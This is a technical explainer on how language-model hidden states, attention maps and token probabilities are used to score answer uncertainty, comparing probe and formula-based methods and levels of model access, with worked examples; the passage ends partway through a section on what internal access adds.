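# Model access and hidden-state uncertainty methods: open weights, black-box APIs and state-space models

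## Hidden states, uncertainty scores and levels of access

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Uncertainty quantification is research on telling them apart by giving each answer a score, meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Some methods compute the score from the text alone, and some from the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Others use hidden states, the vectors the model computes before it produces those probabilities. Hidden states stay on the machine that runs the model unless whoever controls the machine copies them out, so only some users can use methods that depend on them. People often add a second restriction, that hidden-state methods do not apply to state-space models, an alternative to the transformer architecture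 behind most current systems. Judging either restriction requires knowing fairly precisely what a hidden state is and where in the computation it appears.

### One token through a transformer

The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is a convenient example because anyone can download it and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its dimensions. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens from a vocabulary of 201,088 entries. The model looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds a vector of 2,880 numbers for each vocabulary entry. The token's vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position.

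The stream then goes through 36 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block takes in the current vector (after rescaling it, a step known as normalisation), computes an output of the same length, and adds that output to the stream. For one token position:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here, h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, and h(0) is the embedding. The attention write a(l) depends on h(l−1) at this position and at earlier ones (in every second layer of gpt-oss, attention reaches back only 128 tokens). The feed-forward write f(l) depends on h(l−1) + a(l) only at this position. The equation follows *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026). They note that it fits most current models but leave open whether it fits some newer designs, such as those with several parallel residual streams.

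The residual-stream picture comes from interpretability research. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and that all the layers use to pass information to one another. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. So a vector from halfway up the model can hold information that later layers have yet to use, and some of that information may never show in the output.

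A hidden state is indexed by layer and token position. Running a 100-token text through gpt-oss-120b produces 37 vectors per token (the embedding and one after each layer), for a total of 3,700 hidden states containing a little over ten million numbers. The weights are indexed only by layer, because each layer applies the same weights to every token.

Attention produces another set of internal numbers. Each attention block has several "heads" that work in parallel. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can reach, turns the comparisons into weights, and combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The full table of a head's weights is its *attention map*. With 64 heads in each of 36 layers, gpt-oss-120b computes 2,304 attention maps for every text. In a transformer, attention is the only step that moves information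 from one token's position to another's. Methods that read attention maps need a model with attention layers, while those that read h(l) need only a residual stream.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, which has one row per vocabulary entry. The result is 201,088 numbers, called *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If the vocabulary had three entries with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A decoding procedure then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities. The model appends the token to the text and repeats the whole pass for the next position. A token's *logprob* is the logarithm of its probability (−0.41 for the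 first entry in the example), and the logprobs of the tokens in an answer add up to the answer's log-probability.

The final normalisation is easy to overlook, but it changes the last layer's output, and a classifier fitted to one version can fail on the other. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, includes both versions among the 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers it records at the last token of the prompt. As a check, the study recomputes the logits from both versions and allows a deviation of at most 0.25 anywhere in the vocabulary.

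Each step towards the output also discards information. Liang and colleagues point out that normalisation discards the length of the vector, and that softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Anyone with the last hidden state and the unembedding matrix can compute the probabilities, but recovering the hidden state from the output is harder. With all 201,088 logits and the matrix, one could in general solve for the last normalised vector, but not for the states of the middle layers. A single logprob is far from enough to recover even that last vector.

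### Two meanings of "hidden state"

In work on transformers, a hidden state is one of the vectors h(l). *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) defines hidden states as the vectors that the intermediate layers produce for each generated token. Other authors call these vectors activations, representations or embeddings.

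In work on state-space models such as Mamba, "hidden state" often means the fixed-size memory that a layer updates at every token and carries forward to the next, rather than the residual-stream vectors. Those vectors accumulate as the text grows, one per layer per token, while the memory stays the same size and its contents change with each token. State-space models have both, because their layers also add their outputs to a residual stream. A sentence like "the method reads the model's hidden state" is therefore ambiguous for state-space models, the very models for which the method's applicability is in question.

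From here on, *hidden state* means the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position, in any architecture. The memory of a state-space layer is called the *recurrent state*.

Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, use the phrase "latent state-space dynamics" to mean that one can treat any language model as a dynamical system and fit equations to its output from outside. Their method has no special connection to state-space models such as Mamba.

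### Scoring the score

An *uncertainty score* is a function U(x, y) that takes a question x and an answer y and returns one number. A simple example is the negative of the average logprob of the answer's tokens, which is high when the tokens are improbable. Kang and colleagues distinguish these scores from scores for the question alone, which estimate how unreliable the model's answers to it tend to be.

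Uncertainty has no ground truth, so researchers have to evaluate a score against something else. Liang and colleagues find that most papers use correctness, and that many don't state how they test for it. Some papers count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference string, so "10 cents" is wrong when the reference is "$0.10", while others accept any answer with the same meaning. Papers then compare results obtained under different rules as if they measured the same thing. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, handles this by using one model, GPT-4o-mini, to label every response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and then dropping the abstentions. This makes the methods comparable, but any systematic errors in GPT-4o-mini's labels affect all the results.

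The usual summary figure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a model answers four questions and a method scores the answers like this:

| Question | Answer | Verdict | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | wrong | 0.9 |
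| Year the Titanic sank | 1912 | right | 0.6 |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | Jane Austen | wrong | 0.4 |
| Chemical symbol for gold | Au | right | 0.1 |

There are two wrong answers and two right ones, which make four pairs to compare. "Sydney" outscores both right answers. "Jane Austen" outscores "Au" but not "1912". Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ordering gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

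AUROC is named after another way of calculating it. If every answer scoring above a chosen threshold is flagged, some share of the wrong answers is caught and some share of the right answers is flagged by mistake. With a threshold of 0.5, the method above catches "Sydney", misses "Jane Austen" and wrongly flags "1912". Plotting the two shares against each other for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the AUROC is the area under it.

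AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all four by ten would leave it at 0.75, so a high AUROC does not mean that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of error. It also does not determine where an operator should set the threshold.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

The uncertainty methods a user can apply depend on their level of access to the model. With *white-box* access, the user can read internal vectors such as hidden states, usually by running the weights. With *grey-box* access, the user gets the probabilities of output tokens but no internal vectors, and with *black-box* access, only the generated text. Kang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Wilson and Akrout all use roughly these definitions.

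Many other papers count token probabilities as white-box access. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, June 2026), a survey, does so and uses only two levels of access. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same two-way split. In the software package described in *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), "white-box" methods need only the logprobs that some commercial APIs return.

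The labels of individual methods change accordingly. *Semantic entropy* samples several answers to the same question and measures how widely they spread over distinct meanings. *P(True)* asks the model whether its own answer is true.

| Source | Token probabilities | Semantic entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | grey-box | grey-box | black-box |
| Li and colleagues | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box (as "self-evaluation") |
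| Ou and colleagues | white-box | white-box | white-box |
| Bouchard and colleagues | white-box | white-box; black-box in its discrete version | white-box |

P(True) has received all three labels, probably because it asks the model a question in plain text, as a black-box method would, but in its standard form uses the probability of the reply as the score. The label for semantic entropy depends partly on the variant, since the discrete version doesn't use token probabilities.

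The broad sense of "white-box" is the most likely to mislead. Ou and colleagues' table applies the label both to perplexity, which takes a few lines of arithmetic on logprobs, and to deep ensembles, which require training several complete models. A reader who sees there that white-box methods do better cannot conclude that access to weights would help, because the advantage might come entirely from token probabilities.

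Work on auditing moves the boundaries between access levels in the other direction. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines grey-box access so that it can include the activations of inner neurons, and white-box access as full access, including weights, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the levels as cumulative and reserves white-box for full activations, weights and architecture. A method that only reads hidden states needs much less than white-box access under either definition. An auditor could run it with the activations alone, which would count as grey-box access under the 2024 paper's definitions. With any paper, it is safest to check what the method takes as input instead of relying on the label.

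Access is also a relation between a user and a model, which phrases like "a black-box model" obscure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through a case in which a financial firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model, and the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. Three parties investigate. The model's provider has the weights and training data, the firm has its own logs, prompts and retrieval store, and an outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs. In the paper's terms they hold white-box, grey-box and black-box access to the same system at the same time. (Its grey-box is about deployment records and has little to do with token probabilities, which makes yet another convention.)

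Access to hidden states also depends on who is using the model and how. *GENUINE* (2025), a paper on uncertainty estimation, describes features from hidden layers as "available only in open-source LLMs". That is close to true for an outside researcher but false for the company that runs a closed model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put probes, small classifiers that read hidden states, into user-facing versions of Gemini, whose weights Google does not publish. Those probes are used to detect attempts at cyber misuse, not to estimate whether an answer is wrong, but they need the same access. Even when a model's weights are public, a customer who uses it through a hosting company's API cannot read its hidden states there if the API returns only text.

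## How hidden-state methods compute an uncertainty score

Hidden-state methods reduce a hidden state, which is a list of thousands of numbers, to a single uncertainty score. Most use a probe, which learns the mapping from examples, but a few use a fixed formula instead. Depending on the method, a user may need labelled answers, extra sampled answers or attention maps as well as access to the model.

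### Training a probe

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, write probe training as a general algorithm. In its simplest form it goes like this:

1. Put a few thousand questions with reference answers to the model and store what it writes.
2. Compare each answer with its reference and give it a label z, which is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.
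3. For each question and answer, save the hidden state h at one chosen layer and token position, often the last token of the answer.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts z from h.
5. For a new answer, save the hidden state at the same layer and position and put it through the fitted regression. The result is the uncertainty score.

Liu and colleagues' version predicts a quality score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no label. Its inputs are the hidden states and the entropy of the model's token probabilities.

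The rule for labelling answers right or wrong can change a method's measured performance. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counted an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L, passed a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the method's AUROC from 0.764 to 0.835 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, even though the answers and their uncertainty scores stayed the same.

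Logistic regression multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Fitting means finding the w and b that make the average loss over the training answers small. The loss for one answer is

−[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

which is near zero when p is close to the label and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong end.

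Take an imaginary model whose hidden states have four numbers instead of the 2,880 in gpt-oss-120b. Partway through training, the probe has w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.1, 1.2) and b = −0.4. The next training example is the wrong answer "Sydney", with hidden state h = (1.0, 0.4, −2.0, 0.5) and label z = 1. Then

w·h + b = 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.6

and p = σ(0.6) = 0.65. The probe leans the right way, but not far enough. Gradient descent corrects it by adding a multiple of (z − p)h to the weights and the same multiple of (z − p) to the constant. With a step size of 0.5, the new values are w = (0.98, −0.43, −0.25, 1.29) and b = −0.22, and "Sydney" now scores 0.85. The third weight has changed sign, because the third number in this hidden state was large and negative. Real training repeats such corrections over all the examples until the loss stops falling.

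Suppose training stops here and a new answer arrives with hidden state (−0.5, 1.2, 1.0, 0.1). The weighted sum is −1.35, so the uncertainty score is 0.21. The probe does only this calculation at run time, which takes far less computation than generating one token.

A regression with thousands of weights and only a few thousand training examples can fit chance patterns in those examples. Standard software therefore penalizes large weights, and researchers measure AUROC on answers they kept out of training.

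### Why a probe belongs to one model

The fitted w is a direction in the space of one model's hidden states, and it has no meaning in another model's space. For example, we can build a second model from the four-number one by moving the last number of every hidden state to the front and reordering every weight that reads from or writes to the residual stream in the same way. The second model gives every token exactly the same probability as the first. But its hidden state for "Sydney" is (0.5, 1.0, 0.4, −2.0), and the probe that gave 0.85 now gives 0.06 because it multiplies the same four numbers by the wrong weights.

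Someone who knew the reordering could repair the probe by reordering its weights to match. More generally, if the second model's states were h′ = Qh for some invertible matrix Q, the weights (Q⁻¹)ᵀw would give the same scores. Separately trained models have no such exact relation. Each starts from its own random weights, and training depends only on the output probabilities, so nothing makes two models store the same information in the same coordinates. One could estimate an approximate Q by running the same texts through both models, but that requires access to both models' hidden states. The vectors often differ in length too. A probe for gpt-oss-120b has 2,880 weights, while a Gemma 4 31B state has 5,376 numbers, so the probe can't be applied to it directly.

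The hidden states come from the model that reads the text, which need not be the model that wrote it. Liu and colleagues point out that any model with readable internals can take a question and an answer it did not write as input and produce hidden states for them. A probe fitted on those states is a probe of the reading model. An open model can therefore serve as an observer model, processing text written by a closed one.

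Researchers fit a new probe for each model and usually for each layer. Many also fit one for each dataset, since a probe often loses accuracy on new kinds of questions even when the model stays the same.

### What the probe learns to predict

The design that later papers most often use as a baseline comes from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*. They trained on statements instead of answers. From tables of facts about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies they built true sentences, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by borrowing a value from another row, such as 34. A sixth topic, general science, came from ChatGPT and two human checkers. The 6,084 sentences went through two open models of that time, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, and a small neural network learned to classify the resulting vectors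 of 4,096 numbers. It has three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units:

p = σ(w·r(W₃ r(W₂ r(W₁h))) + b)

where r replaces negative numbers with zero (each W also comes with a constant, omitted here). Here p is the probability that the statement is true, so 1 − p serves as the uncertainty score.

For each of the six topics, the classifier was trained on the other five and tested on the one left out. Half the sentences were true. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, but it varied widely by topic. For OPT-6.7b, the best layer reached 81% on cities and only 61% on animals. The same classifier trained on vectors from BERT, a smaller and older text model, reached 54%. The wording of the sentences therefore revealed little about whether they were true, and the signal had to come from what the larger models had computed about them. OPT-6.7b also scored 54% when asked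 directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

Somebody has to know the truth to label these examples. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid that by changing what the probe predicts. Their target is semantic entropy, which one can compute for any question without knowing its answer. For each training question they

- generate one answer by always taking the most probable token, and save a hidden state from it;
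- sample ten more answers at random and sort them into groups with the same meaning, using a separate language-inference model to check that each answer implies the other;
- compute H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of the ten answers in group k.

If all ten answers agree, H is 0. A nine-to-one split gives 0.33, a split of six, three and one gives 0.90, and ten different answers give 2.30. Kossen and colleagues then label each H as high or low, using the threshold that minimises the sum of squared distances from each group's mean. For four questions with the entropies above, the threshold falls between 0.90 and 2.30. They then train a logistic regression probe to predict "high" from the hidden state. The ten samples are needed only for training. At run time the probe needs one hidden state, whereas computing semantic entropy directly takes ten extra answers for every question.

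Across several models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the probes predicted the high or low label with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. Even probes on early layers did very well on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, but Kossen and colleagues suspect that they were mostly detecting yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for different meanings. A second experiment gives better evidence that the probe follows the model's uncertainty. When Llama-2-7B was given trivia questions along with a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's entropy estimates also fell, although it had never seen a question with a passage in training.

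Semantic entropy probes predict errors only indirectly. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of zero, so even a perfect probe would give that answer a low uncertainty score. It is unclear how much this weakens error detection. On questions like those in training, Kossen and colleagues found their probes between 2.8 points of AUROC better (a point being 0.01) and 2.0 points worse than linear probes trained on correctness, depending on the model. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a bigger gap, with Azaria and Mitchell's classifier beating the semantic entropy probe in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, once by 18 points. That classifier is a network with over a million weights, so part of the gap may come from its size.

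A third target lies between these two. A model that samples its answers can be right on one try and wrong on the next, so a single answer is a noisy label for the question. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, sample ten answers and use the share of wrong ones as the label. If the most probable answer is right but four of the ten samples are wrong, the usual label is 0 and theirs is 0.4. The loss function above accepts 0.4 as a value of z without any change. Their probe runs before the model has written anything, and it combines the hidden states of all the prompt tokens:

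ĥ = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

The probe learns the vector q together with w and b, so it learns which prompt tokens to use. The method is called "attention probing", but it reads only the model's hidden states, not its attention maps. Across five models of up to 9 billion parameters, switching to the new labels raised AUROC by 0.5 to 4.8 points on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and by 0 to 5.4 points on HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning.

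### Scores from a fixed formula

*INSIDE* does without training altogether. It samples K answers to the same question (ten in the main experiments) and compares them as hidden states instead of as text. From each answer it takes the hidden state at the last token in the middle layer, and it arranges the K vectors as the columns of a matrix Z. The next step is a K-by-K table of how closely the vectors resemble one another:

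Σ = Zᵀ J Z

The matrix J subtracts from each vector the average of its own coordinates, so each entry of Σ is the inner product of two centred vectors. Chen and colleagues call it a covariance matrix. The score, named EigenScore, is

E = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI, and α = 0.001 keeps the determinant above zero. If all the answers mean roughly the same, their vectors nearly coincide, most eigenvalues are close to zero and E is very negative. Varied answers give larger eigenvalues and a higher score.

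In an example with two answers, each vector is scaled so that its inner product with itself is 1. If the vectors' inner product with each other is 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.991 and 0.011, and E = −1.91. If it is 0.2, the eigenvalues are 1.201 and 0.801, and E = −0.02.

The comparison to look at is with *lexical similarity*, which takes the same ten answers and measures how many words they share. Any advantage of EigenScore over it comes from the hidden states and not from the extra sampling. For LLaMA-7B, Chen and colleagues report these AUROCs, counting an answer as right if a separate model finds it close enough in meaning to the reference:

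| Method | Reads | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | token probabilities, one answer | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Lexical similarity | text, ten answers | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| EigenScore | hidden states, ten answers | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

The hidden states add between 2.7 and 6.6 points on three of the datasets and almost nothing on TriviaQA, where most answers are a word or two long and plain token probabilities do best. But shared words are a crude measure of agreement, and a better comparison of the texts would presumably narrow the gap. The EigenScore figures also include the effect of clipping the most extreme 0.2% of activations at each end, which adds about a point on CoQA.

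EigenScore has no fitted weights and depends only on inner products between vectors from the same model, so reordering the coordinates doesn't change the score. It therefore runs without new labels on any model with readable hidden states, but it requires ten generated answers for every question.

Another way to avoid training is to reuse the model's existing weights. Each row of the unembedding matrix is a direction in the same space as the hidden states and corresponds to one token. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) prompt the model to say Yes or No to whether it can answer a question accurately. They then apply the Yes and No rows to the hidden states at every layer for the last few tokens of the prompt, which gives a probability of Yes for each state. The *Internal Confidence* is a weighted average of these probabilities, with most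 weight near the last layer and token. The model does not need to generate any text. Using many states does not always help. With the small model Phi-3.8B, Internal Confidence reached an AUROC of 0.647 on TriviaQA and 0.607 on the science set SciQ, while the probability of Yes from the last layer and token alone reached 0.649 and 0.613. That probability can be read from the model's output probabilities without access to hidden states.

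### Features of the path through the layers

The methods so far treat a hidden state as a finished object. Two very similar states can arise in different ways, however, one from layers that all push in the same direction and the other from layers that partly undo one another's work. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, try to measure the difference. They work with four-option multiple-choice questions and record the feed-forward write f(l) of every layer at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the letter of its answer. The running total

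s(l) = f(1) + f(2) + … + f(l)

traces a path from layer to layer. It leaves out the embedding and the attention writes, so s(l) is not the hidden state, only the part of it that the feed-forward blocks contributed. From the path they compute eleven features at each layer. Below, L is the last layer, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles, −1 if opposite).

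| Feature at layer l | Formula |
|---|---|
| Relative update size | ‖f(l)‖ / average of ‖f‖ over all layers |
| Share of path covered | (‖f(1)‖ + … + ‖f(l)‖) / (‖f(1)‖ + … + ‖f(L)‖) |
| Agreement with previous update | cos(f(l−1), f(l)) |
| Curvature | 1 − cos(f(l−1), f(l)) |
| Agreement with running total | cos(f(l), s(l−1)) |
| Closeness to endpoint | cos(s(l), s(L)) |
| Update towards endpoint (listed twice, under two names) | cos(f(l), s(L)) |
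| Update against endpoint | max(0, −cos(f(l), s(L))) |
| Sideways share of update | √(1 − cos²(f(l), s(L))) |
| Straightness | ‖s(l)‖ / (‖f(1)‖ + … + ‖f(l)‖) |

If the first two layers of a three-layer model write the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the running total is (1, 1). If the third layer then writes (1, 0), which agrees in direction with the running total (cosine 0.71), the path ends at (2, 1) and its straightness is 2.24/3 = 0.75. If the third layer writes (−1, 0) instead, the cosine is −0.71, the path ends at (0, 1), and the straightness is 1/3 = 0.33.

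One of the eleven features appears twice, as Eusebi and colleagues acknowledge, so only ten are distinct. One of those ten, curvature, is one minus another feature. Each feature is computed at every layer, so a model with 80 layers yields 800 distinct numbers. The probe takes these numbers and a second copy of them multiplied by the model's probability for its chosen answer, which lets a sharp turn count for more when the model is confident. A logistic regression then predicts the chance of error, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.

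The measure of success is the *area under the risk-coverage curve*. To compute it, one ranks the answers by confidence, finds the error rate among the most confident ones, and averages that rate over every possible cut-off. Lower is better, and a random order scores the same as the model's overall error rate. Eusebi and colleagues tested 9 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters on 5 datasets of 10,000 questions each. Their baseline was the *maximum softmax probability*, the model's probability for the option it chose. The probe beat this baseline in 41 of the 45 model-dataset pairs and was worse by at most 0.2 percentage points in the other four. Its largest gain was 21.8 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on the exam questions of MMLU.

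However, the baseline uses no labels, while each probe had thousands. A fairer comparison is with the paper's other probe, a neural network that reads the complete hidden states of all layers. The trajectory probe matched or beat it in 24 pairs, came within 2 points in another 6, and did clearly worse in the remaining 15. Some of those 15 are cases where the trajectory probe's gain over the baseline looks largest. When Llama-3.1-8B had to judge document summaries, the baseline scored 42.2, the trajectory probe 21.1 and the hidden-state probe 13.0. Compressing the states into a few geometric features makes the probe easier to inspect but loses a good deal of signal on tasks like this one.

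The features depend only on lengths and angles, so reordering the coordinates would not change them. But the fitted weights are specific to particular layers of a particular model. Eusebi and colleagues fit a separate probe for each model and task.

### Methods that read attention maps

Some methods that people group with hidden-state methods use other signals. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) describes RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification), which combines attention weights with token probabilities, without using hidden states or labels.

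It started from an observation about a few attention heads that normally put a lot of weight on the token just before the current one. That weight tends to drop when the model writes something false. Asked what King Henry holds in a portrait of Henry VIII, Llama-3.1 8B wrote that it was a falcon (he holds gloves and a dagger). In layer 29, one head attended strongly to the previous token throughout the answer, except at "falcon". Averaging over all the heads of a layer hides the effect almost completely, so RAUQ picks from each layer the head with the highest average weight on the previous token. Writing A(i) for that head's weight from answer token i to token i − 1, and p(i) for the probability of token i, it computes a running confidence:

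c(1) = p(1)

c(i) = αp(i) + (1 − α)A(i)c(i−1)

A layer's score is the average of −log c(i) over the answer, and the final score is the highest layer score in the middle third of the model.

Suppose that α = 0.2, confidence is 0.63 after two tokens, and the third token has probability 0.9. If the head's weight on the previous token is 0.7, confidence becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.63 = 0.53. If the weight is 0.1, confidence becomes 0.23. A method that uses only token probabilities would not distinguish the two cases, because the token's probability is the same in both.

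Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ with 15 other methods on 12 datasets of questions, summaries and translations. For the four main models, RAUQ ranked first or second on average in each type of task. Generating an answer took 1.17 seconds with RAUQ and 1.16 without it, while methods that sample several answers multiplied the time by five or more. Attention accounts for only part of RAUQ's performance. On Llama-3.1 8B, restricting an older attention-only method to answer tokens and the selected heads raised its score from 0.069 to 0.144, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one. The full method, which adds token probabilities and the running update, reached 0.413. For instruction-tuned models, the kind people chat with, Vazhentsev and colleagues set α to 0.9, which puts most of the weight on the token's own confidence. Replacing the attention weights with gradient-based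 scores for the same heads lowered performance by only 0.4% on average.

ICR Probe uses attention maps and hidden states together. For token i, Zhang and colleagues take the total change that a layer makes to the residual stream,

d(l) = h(l) − h(l−1) = a(l) + f(l)

and measure how far it points towards the hidden state of each token j in the text, by projecting d onto that state. A softmax turns these projections into a distribution over tokens. The attention weights of the layer, averaged over heads, give a second distribution over the same tokens. The score for the layer is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 if they have nothing in common:

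ICR(l) = JSD(projections, attention)

Averaging over tokens leaves one number per layer, and a small neural network learns to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right.

Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward block did. That reading is open to doubt. An attention head multiplies what it collects by weight matrices before adding it to the stream, so even an update due entirely to attention need not point towards the tokens it came from. The score can still be a useful input to a classifier. ICR Probe had the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, with under 16,000 parameters. The paper's experiments on Gemma-2 9B also include a version that replaces the attention map with equal weights on all tokens:

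| Method on Gemma-2 9B (AUROC) | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.810 | 0.718 | 0.819 | 0.775 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.643 | 0.642 | 0.636 | 0.783 |
| ICR Probe | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
| ICR Probe without attention maps | 0.799 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.772 |

Without the maps, the method loses 3 to 6 points. It keeps most of its accuracy, but on three of the four datasets it does slightly worse than the much older classifier, which uses the hidden state of a single layer.

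### What each method has to read

Middle layers usually give the best signal. Azaria and Mitchell got 71% accuracy from the 20th of OPT-6.7b's 32 layers and 64% from the last. Chen and colleagues found that EigenScore works best near the middle of the model, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev also found the strongest signal in intermediate layers. When Zhang and colleagues removed groups of layers from ICR Probe, losing the middle group hurt most on three of four datasets. Semantic entropy probes are a partial exception because they improve towards the later layers for short answers, though they more often peak in the middle for longer ones. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the states near the end of the model mostly serve to predict the next token, which in a long answer often depends more on grammar than on whether the answer is right. A user who could obtain only the last layer's vector would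 therefore often miss the best signal.

The best token position depends on when the score is needed. Kossen and colleagues found that reading the last prompt token, before the model writes anything, is slightly less accurate than reading the end of the answer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that scoring before generation lowers AUROC by about 4% on SQuAD and 7% on HotpotQA, on average. However, it lets the user send a doubtful question elsewhere without generating an answer first.

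Methods also differ in which internal vectors they need. Most probes work with software that returns only the hidden state after each layer. The trajectory method needs the feed-forward block's output separately, and the difference between successive hidden states gives only the sum of the attention and feed-forward outputs. Eusebi and colleagues therefore attached their own code to each layer's feed-forward block to record its output.

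In the table below, "answers" is the number of answers the model must generate per question at run time. Zero means that one pass over the prompt is enough.

| Method | What it reads | Layers | Token positions | When | Answers | Labels for training | Attention maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | hidden state | one | last token of the statement | after | 1 | true or false | no |
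| Semantic entropy probe | hidden state | one, middle to late | last token of the prompt or of the answer | before or after | 0 or 1 | semantic entropy of ten samples | no |
| Soft-target probe | hidden states | one, near the middle | all prompt tokens | before | 0 | share of ten samples that are wrong | no |
| EigenScore | hidden states | middle | last token of each answer | after | 10 | none | no |
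| Internal Confidence | hidden states, unembedding matrix | all | last few prompt tokens | before | 0 | none | no |
| Trajectory probe | feed-forward writes, answer probability | all | last prompt token | before | 0 | right or wrong | no |
| RAUQ | attention weights, token probabilities | middle third | all answer tokens | after | 1 | none | yes |
| ICR Probe | hidden states, attention weights | all | average over tokens | after | 1 | right or wrong | yes |

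## How much internal access adds to the estimate

Access to hidden states improves an uncertainty estimate only if a score that uses them beats the best score one can build without them. A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones does not show this on its own, because the token probabilities, or the answers themselves, may contain the same information.

### What each signal determines

Liang and colleagues put the signals in the order in which the model computes them:

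layer writes → hidden state → token probabilities → distribution over meanings

Each item determines the next. The model itself computes everything up to the token probabilities. The distribution over meanings comes from multiplying those probabilities along each possible answer, then adding the results for answers that share a meaning. This last step also needs a rule from outside the model for deciding when two answers mean the same thing. In practice, researchers estimate the distribution from a handful of samples.

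None of these steps can be undone in general, because each maps many inputs to the same output. This gives a condition for when internal access is needed, in terms of the earlier signal *a*, the later signal g(a), and the quantity to estimate, T.

- If T depends only on g(a), the later signal is sufficient.
- If two cases a and b have g(a) = g(b) but T(a) ≠ T(b), no method that reads only the later signal can recover T.

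The second case can occur in a two-layer model with two-number hidden states and one-token answers. After layer 1, the state is (2, 1) on question A and (2, −1) on question B. Layer 2 then adds (0, −1) on A and (0, 1) on B, so both questions end at (2, 0) and every token has the same probability on both. Suppose the model's answer is wrong on A and right on B. Any score computed from the probabilities is the same for both questions, and sampling more answers doesn't help, since both sets of samples come from the same distribution. But a probe on layer 1 with weights (0, 1) gives A the higher score.

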